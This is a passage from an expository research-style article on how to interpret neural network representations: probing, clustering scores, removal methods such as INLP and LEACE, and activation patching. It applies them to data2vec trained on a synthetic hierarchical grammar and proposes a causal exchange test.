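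| Probe | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | after block 1 | after block 2 | after block 3 |
| 96 hidden units | in the tokens | after block 1 | after block 2 |
| 3,456 hidden units | in the tokens | in the tokens | after block 1 |

The encoder is the same in every row. Korchinski and colleagues used a nonlinear probe with 4,096 hidden units, which would be large enough for the last row in this setting.

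The layer at which a feature seems to appear also depends on the chosen accuracy threshold. In Huo and Dunbar's measurements of HuBERT, phones count as appearing in layer 1 if the threshold is 70%, around layer 5 if it is 80%, and around layer 9 if it is 86%.

The clustering score uses no probe, so probe size doesn't affect it, but it doesn't measure information either. With squared distances, C₁ is 0.5 if the codes for the parent and the pair are equally strong. Doubling the strength of the parent's code raises C₁ to 0.8 without adding information. Saying that level 3 "first appears" after block 3 of data2vec means that the level-3 latents start to noticeably affect distances there, and how large an effect counts as noticeable is again a choice.

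### Encoders trained on meaningless tasks

An accurate probe also doesn't show that the training objective taught the encoder the property being probed. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) trained BERT models on objectives that seem to have little to do with grammar. One model had to predict the remainder when the sum of a masked word's numerical character codes is divided by 5. Another had to predict a class from 0 to 4 that the researchers had assigned at random. They then used probes with a hidden layer to test each encoder for nine properties of English sentences. The table gives the accuracy for four of these properties on the best layer of the 12-layer models, next to an earlier result for an untrained BERT.

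| Property | Masked words | Character sum | Random class | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 88.5% | 88.7% | 72.1% | 63.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 87.4% | 89.1% | 74.3% | 67.4% |
| Main phrases of the sentence | 76.9% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 55.2% |
| Whether two words have swapped places | 86.5% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 50.1% |

The paper's text attributes the 83.6% score for the main phrases to masked language modelling, but its results table lists that score for a model trained to detect replaced words. The character-sum model therefore beat the masked language model on this property by 4.5 points.

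Predicting a word's character sum can still teach a model about context, because each word always has the same sum, so any context that helps predict the word can also help predict the sum. In the small grammar, suppose a learner predicts only whether the next token is 0. The probability of 0 is 1/4 after A, 1/3 after B and 0 after C, so the three parents still differ, and synonyms still share a context vector. If the learner instead predicts only whether the next token is 2, the probability is 1/2 after both A and C, and it can no longer use the next token to tell them apart. A crude target can therefore preserve much of the structure, depending on which tokens it merges.

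The random class result is harder to explain. In the 12-layer models, predicting a random class gave much worse results than predicting masked words, but in the 4-layer models the two were close (85.5% against 86.4% for tense). Alajrami and Aletras suggest that models mainly learn which words occur together, and that data and model size may matter more than the objective. But if a masked word gets a new random class each time, learning which words occur together doesn't help predict the class. The probes may have learned much of the task from their own training, since they trained on 100,000 labelled sentences. An untrained 4-layer model would help test this, but the comparison includes an untrained model only at the larger size.

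In English, even an untrained encoder may pass on useful clues, such as a verb form that reveals the tense. The grammar has no such clues, so an untrained encoder should not place real synonyms closer together than strings grouped at random. A score clearly above the untrained encoder's must therefore come from training on the strings. It still doesn't show that predicting latents was necessary, since a model that predicts masked tokens should also cluster synonyms if it has enough data.

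### When a few directions dominate the distances

Distances can depend on a tiny part of a representation. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four text models with 768-number vectors. In the later layers, between one and five of these numbers largely determined the cosine similarity between words. After they removed a single number from the vectors in layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. They found similar results for straight-line distance. The dominant numbers were strongly related to a word's position and to punctuation, and were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

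This problem only partly affects the clustering score. A large constant value cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. So does a number that depends only on position, if the two strings are compared position by position. But a large number that varies with the tokens can dominate the score. With squared distances, C_ℓ is an average of the scores for the individual numbers, weighted by their variance. If one of data2vec's 2,048 numbers has 80% of the variance and just records the token, C₁ is about 0.2 even when all the others cluster synonyms perfectly. If only that number clusters synonyms, C₁ is about 0.8.

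Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation. C_ℓ then becomes the plain average over all 2,048 numbers. Standardising stops one number from dominating, but numbers that are mostly noise then count as much as the others. Korchinski and colleagues don't report whether they standardised the vectors or whether a few numbers dominated their scores.

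The way networks learn also biases their hidden features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for more than half of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Properties that were rarer in the training data also accounted for less variance.

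The clustering score would be sensitive to the same bias. Suppose a block of data2vec perfectly represents the latents of levels 1, 2 and 3, which account for 55%, 40% and 5% of its variance. Then C₁ is 1, C₂ is about 0.45 and C₃ is about 0.05. Later blocks could read level 3 without error, but someone looking at C₃ might conclude that it had barely formed.

The bias could also distort the curves of score against amount of data. In the experiment with two properties, the variance of the easy property kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the hard property was improving. C₁ could likewise keep rising after data2vec had fully learned level 1.

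It isn't clear which levels the bias would favor in data2vec. Level 1 should have an advantage if the network learns it first. But Lampinen and colleagues found that properties of the overall structure accounted for the most variance in Transformer encoders trained on nested brackets and on sentences from an English-like grammar. The RHM removes two of the known causes of the bias, because every level has the same number of symbols and these are about equally common. A researcher could check for the remaining bias by measuring how much variance each latent accounts for and comparing this with probe accuracy.

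Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, doubt that a better distance measure alone can solve the problem, since cosine similarity gave similar biases. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data, in which a system can calculate correctly at every step even though its internal states reveal no readable structure. A low clustering score therefore can't prove that the network lacks a latent.

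### From clustered synonyms to a clustering algorithm

Korchinski and colleagues call their scores "direct evidence that data2vec's encoder implements the same recursive clustering mechanism" as iterative latent clustering. This goes further than the scores alone allow. The clustering algorithm learns from many strings by counting neighbours, grouping tuples and relabelling the data. A trained encoder receives one string at a time and counts nothing. The scores show that it gives synonyms similar vectors, which is the result one would expect from such a learning process. But other processes can lead to the same result:

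- A network trained to predict the root from labels can group synonyms because they have the same relationship to the root. The supervised convolutional networks did this.
- A network trained on masked tokens can group them because they predict the same visible tokens.
- A programmer who has the rules can build a parser by hand that replaces each tuple with its parent, with no learning at all.
- An encoder can calculate the probability of every possible parent for each group of tokens, as standard parsing algorithms do. In a complete RHM string, the correct parent always has probability 1, so synonyms get the same values.

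How the scores change with the amount of data rules out some of these explanations. The curves for C₃ follow v·m³, whereas a learner that predicts visible tokens would be expected to follow v·m⁵. This is good evidence that data2vec learns from correlations between latents at the same level, and stronger evidence than the final scores alone.

Different procedures can use the same correlations. The stacked network of Korchinski and colleagues shows the same scaling as the original algorithm, but it assigns each tuple to several clusters with different weights, isn't told the number of clusters, and trains all its modules at once. The scaling would therefore fit both a learner that finishes one level before starting the next and one that improves several levels together.

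We could learn more about the process from the mistakes of a partly trained encoder. In the small grammar, A and B have the most similar context vectors, so a learner that relies on the next token should confuse left-hand pairs from A and B most often. A learner that relies on root labels should instead confuse B and C most often, because their root probabilities are the most similar. On the left, A always comes from r1, C always comes from r3, and B comes from r2 two thirds of the time and from r3 otherwise. If the vectors of a half-trained data2vec encoder showed the confusions that its context vectors predict, the case for clustering would be much stronger. Following the scores during training would also help, since the algorithm requires each level to form before the next.

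### What the grammar leaves out

Data2vec may cluster synonyms in the RHM exactly as the theory predicts, but several features of the RHM make this easier than in natural data.

Because the tree always has the same form, the encoder can learn to combine the same positions for every input. In English, however, a single word can change where a phrase begins or ends.

Each tuple has only one parent, so when the whole tuple is visible, the encoder never needs the wider context to identify the latent. In natural language, that context is often necessary, because "bank" can refer to a river or to money, and "visiting relatives" can mean relatives who visit or the act of visiting them. Simple clustering handles such cases badly. If the left-hand pair 00 came from A half the time and from B otherwise, its context vector would lie halfway between those of A and B. The algorithm would have to assign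 00 to one of them or treat it as having its own parent, and either choice would be wrong in some strings. The clustering score would also need a new definition, because 00 and 12 would be synonyms in some contexts and not in others.

The grammar also has no recursion, so no symbol can contain another symbol of the same kind. In English, a clause can contain another clause, so clauses have no fixed level and one can't ask at which block "the clause level" first appears. An encoder with eight blocks also couldn't use a separate block for each layer of nesting in every possible sentence.

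Both the synonym swap and the probes depend on a complete list of latents, which researchers don't have for natural data. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the features that are easiest to detect. Even in their small networks, they could account for every way the hard property was represented only because they had a list of every relevant input pattern. They consider this impractical for most natural systems.

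## Whether the network uses what its layers contain

Even with a complete list of latents, a clustering score or an accurate probe shows only that a layer contains some information, not that later computation depends on it. In a Transformer, a feature that block 2 uses can easily persist to block 8 even if blocks 3 to 8 never use it.

To test whether the network uses a feature, a researcher has to change that feature inside the network and measure what happens to the output. Synonym swaps change the input instead, which changes everything computed from it at once. Korchinski and colleagues changed only inputs, so their scores don't show whether data2vec's predictions depend on the clusters.

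### Information that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one English sentence follows from another. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000 training examples. They then trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences. For comparison, they trained the same network on equally many examples with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment with singular subjects and singular objects. These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages over the words of a sentence (chance is 50%):

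| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that training started with. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the accuracies for tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above chance and nearly equal. The control was imperfect because the automatic tense labels agreed with an existing set in only 89% of cases, so some present-tense sentences probably remained.

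A synthetic task avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random, so its presence had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well when the network had fewer hidden units. data2vec's encoder has 2,048 numbers per position to represent a language with 16 symbols per level, so it has plenty of room for information it doesn't need.

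### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's vectors. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from a layer's vectors.
2. Delete the directions the classifier relies on, by projecting the vectors onto the directions that remain.
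3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the network and measure how well it still predicts words.

Any deletion can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they added the correct labels back and retrained the output layer to check whether the missing property explained the damage. The table shows results for the last layer with the words left visible. In this setting, the intact BERT identifies about 94% of the words.

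| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Word class, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Word class, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

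A probe can read phrase boundaries from the last layer quite well, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removal hurt prediction, though six is a small number for a correlation. This result also applies only to the last layer. When the predicted word was masked, as in training, removing phrase boundary information did the most harm in layers 5 to 7.

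For masked words, the 12 word classes mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, but a probe could decode them accurately only towards the end of the network. So the block after which a latent is easiest to decode in data2vec may not be the one where it matters most.

### When removal takes too much or too little

INLP deleted 738 directions to remove grammatical relations, from vectors with only 768 numbers. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with INLP and two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, based on the average vector of each label. LEACE removes everything a linear classifier could use while changing the vectors as little as possible. The numbers are word accuracies, with those after random removal in brackets:

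| Method | Grammatical relation | Word class, 45 types | Word class, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so its results are not evidence of whether BERT uses those properties. The gentler methods passed this control every time. Their results support the conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the loss is 7 to 15 points instead of about 85.

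Linear removal can also leave behind information about the parent. Suppose a layer of data2vec has a separate, equally strong code for each of the 96 legal pairs of tokens. After LEACE removes the parent, the average vector is the same for every parent, so a linear probe can't predict the parent better than chance. But the 96 vectors still differ, and the next block's feed-forward network could compute the parent from them. If the layer had merged the synonyms completely, LEACE would leave no information about the parent, so removal is most thorough where clustering is strongest.

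Later layers of BERT seem to recover information that removal leaves behind in an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 word classes from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) scored causal probing methods on completeness (whether separate probes find the property changed as intended) and selectivity (whether other properties stay the same). In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity when it removed the distinction between singular and plural subjects. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers but changes singular to plural instead of removing the distinction, scored 1.00 and 0.72. No method was reliable in all layers, but methods that changed a property's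 value did better than those that removed it.

Canby and colleagues suggest this is because the subject of every English sentence has a number, so a vector without number corresponds to no possible input. Likewise, every pair in the grammar has a parent, so a vector without parent information corresponds to no possible input. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced AlterRep in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They used it to change how BERT represents the boundaries of relative clauses, and BERT's word predictions changed in line with English grammar.

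### Exchanging activations between two inputs

A researcher can also take the new value from a real input. This is activation patching, or an interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts:

1. Run the donor prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and store its activations.
2. Run the recipient prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome".
3. Run the recipient prompt again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the donor's.

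If the answer shifts towards "Paris", later layers used something in the exchanged vector. If it doesn't, the information may have been somewhere else.

A whole vector contains many features, so researchers often exchange only a part of it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write this as

new vector = W⁻¹[(I − D)·W·h(recipient) + D·W·h(donor)].

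The matrix W converts a vector h into coordinates in which some entries represent the feature, D selects those entries, and I is the identity matrix. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, trains W until the exchanges produce the desired answers.

Combining parts of two natural vectors can produce one that no input would produce. Suppose all natural vectors of a class lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. If the donor is at (r, 0) and the recipient at (0, r), taking one coordinate from each gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the origin. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produce such unnatural vectors. These are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can also activate pathways that are inactive on every natural input. The exchange then gives the expected answer through a computation the network doesn't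 normally perform.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this risk by planting silent pathways in four language models and running 1.4 million interventions. When they trained distributed alignment search on a choice between "he" and "she", most of its successes ran through the planted pathways, including 81 to 100% for the kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect. The distance between a changed vector and the nearest natural one didn't reveal these cases.

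In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one subject–verb agreement test where the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the feature. So the risk seems greatest when an optimiser searches for an exchange that works. The check can miss pathways in which each individual unit stays within its normal range.

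Even an exchange of activations that takes the normal route doesn't measure the effect of one component alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured effect also includes interactions with the rest of the network, which grow with the distance between the original and new activations. The donor and recipient should therefore be as similar as possible.

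An intervention can also have little effect because another part of the network compensates. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), when researchers disable one attention layer in a language model, a later one often appears to take over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example with an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

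*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. They look unimportant when researchers disable them one at a time, and become important only when the three main heads are disabled too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some compensation to heads that already act as counterweights in the intact network, rather than to heads responding to damage.

### Causal tests on networks trained on artificial data

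No test of this kind on data2vec turns up among published studies of the RHM or of other grammar-trained networks, although one may exist under a different description. The closest results concern other networks:

- Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained sparse autoencoders on models of nested brackets, arithmetic-like expressions and a simple English grammar. Some of the features they found matched properties of the input, but changing them did not always affect the model's computation.
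- *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports exchanges in two-layer networks trained on sequences with hidden causes. In 31 networks, exchanging the first attention layer's output transferred most of the relevant distinction and exchanging the second's almost none. In 14 others, it was the reverse.

The second result matters for data2vec because networks trained on the same kind of task can perform the same function in different layers. A causal test should therefore cover several trained encoders.

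### A test the grammar allows

A possible test is to exchange the code of a latent between two strings and check whether the prediction at a nearby masked position changes as the grammar requires. Nobody seems to have run this test.

Masking the third token of the string 1220 in the small grammar leaves 12 on the left and a pair ending in 0 on the right. The left-hand pair comes from A, and the right-hand pair is either 00 from A or 20 from B. The root rules allow AB but not AA, so the masked token must be 2. If the left-hand parent were B, both BA and BB would be possible, and the masked token would be 0 or 2 with equal probability. C can't be the left-hand parent, because it only combines with another C, which never produces a pair ending in 0. A suitable donor is therefore the string that starts with 01, ends in 0 and has the same mask.

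The vectors at the first two positions may contain both the parent and the particular pair of tokens. To separate them, one can run every synonym of each parent with the rest of the string unchanged and average the resulting vectors. The parent's code is then exchanged by adding the difference between these averages:

new vector = old vector + (average over B's pairs) − (average over A's pairs).

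This leaves the old pair's deviation from its parent's average in place. One can also do the opposite, keeping the average for A and replacing only the deviation. The exchanges should have the following effects on the masked token:

| What changes at the first two positions | If later blocks use the parent | If later blocks use the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vectors, from the synonym 00 | 2 | 2 |
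| Whole vectors, from 01 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Only the parent's part, from A to B | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Only the pair's part, from 12 to 01 | 2 | 0 or 2 |

The first two exchanges check that the method works, because any encoder that predicts correctly should pass them if the masked position hasn't yet collected the information. Only the last two can distinguish the explanations. They need no trained search, which reduces the risk of finding an artificial pathway. When the clustering is stronger, the leftover deviation is smaller and the new vector is more like a natural one.

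data2vec outputs a vector rather than probabilities, but the grammar also determines what this vector should be. Under a squared loss, the best prediction is an average, so after the change from A to B the output at the third position should lie halfway between the teacher's targets for 0100 and 0120. The smooth L1 loss that Korchinski and colleagues normally used is also quadratic as long as no single error exceeds 4.

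In the 16-token language, a latent's code may be present at every position below it, so the exchange should cover all of them. These are the predictions of the layer-by-layer account:

| Level exchanged | Positions exchanged | Should first work after | Masked symbol whose prediction should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–4 | block 1 | token 1 |
| 2 | 5–8 | block 2 | level-1 latent above tokens 1–2 |
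| 3 | 9–16 | block 3 | level-2 latent above tokens 1–4 |

All tokens below the predicted symbol should be masked, or the network could infer the symbol from them. For level 3 this means masking four neighbouring tokens. If the masks fall independently, a given group of four is fully masked in only about one training string in 2,000, so one would first have to check that the intact encoder predicts well in such cases.

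### What each result would mean

The account would gain strong support if, from the block where that level first clusters, exchanging the parent's part moved the output most of the way to the required vector, while exchanging the pair's part had little effect. A further measurement could test whether the network builds each level from the one below. If it does, a level-1 exchange after block 1 should change the level-2 code after block 2 when the new pair of level-1 latents has a different parent, but not when the new pair is a synonym of the old one.

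If only the part specific to the pair affected the prediction, the clusters would be present, but the later blocks would be using the remaining information about the tokens instead. If the level-1 exchange changed the masked prediction but not the level-2 code, the encoder would be using level 1 without building level 2 from it. If clustering at level 3 appeared after block 3 but a level-3 exchange first had an effect after, for example, block 6, clustering would be a poor guide to where the network starts using that level.

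If all the exchanges failed, including those of whole vectors, the result would be harder to interpret. The masked position might already have collected the information, or other positions might hold copies of it. Repeating the exchange after earlier blocks and at more positions would help distinguish these cases.

Repeating the test on an encoder trained with masked language modelling would show whether the result depends on predicting latents. If the exchanges worked equally well there, building each level from the one below would be a more general way for Transformers to process this language.
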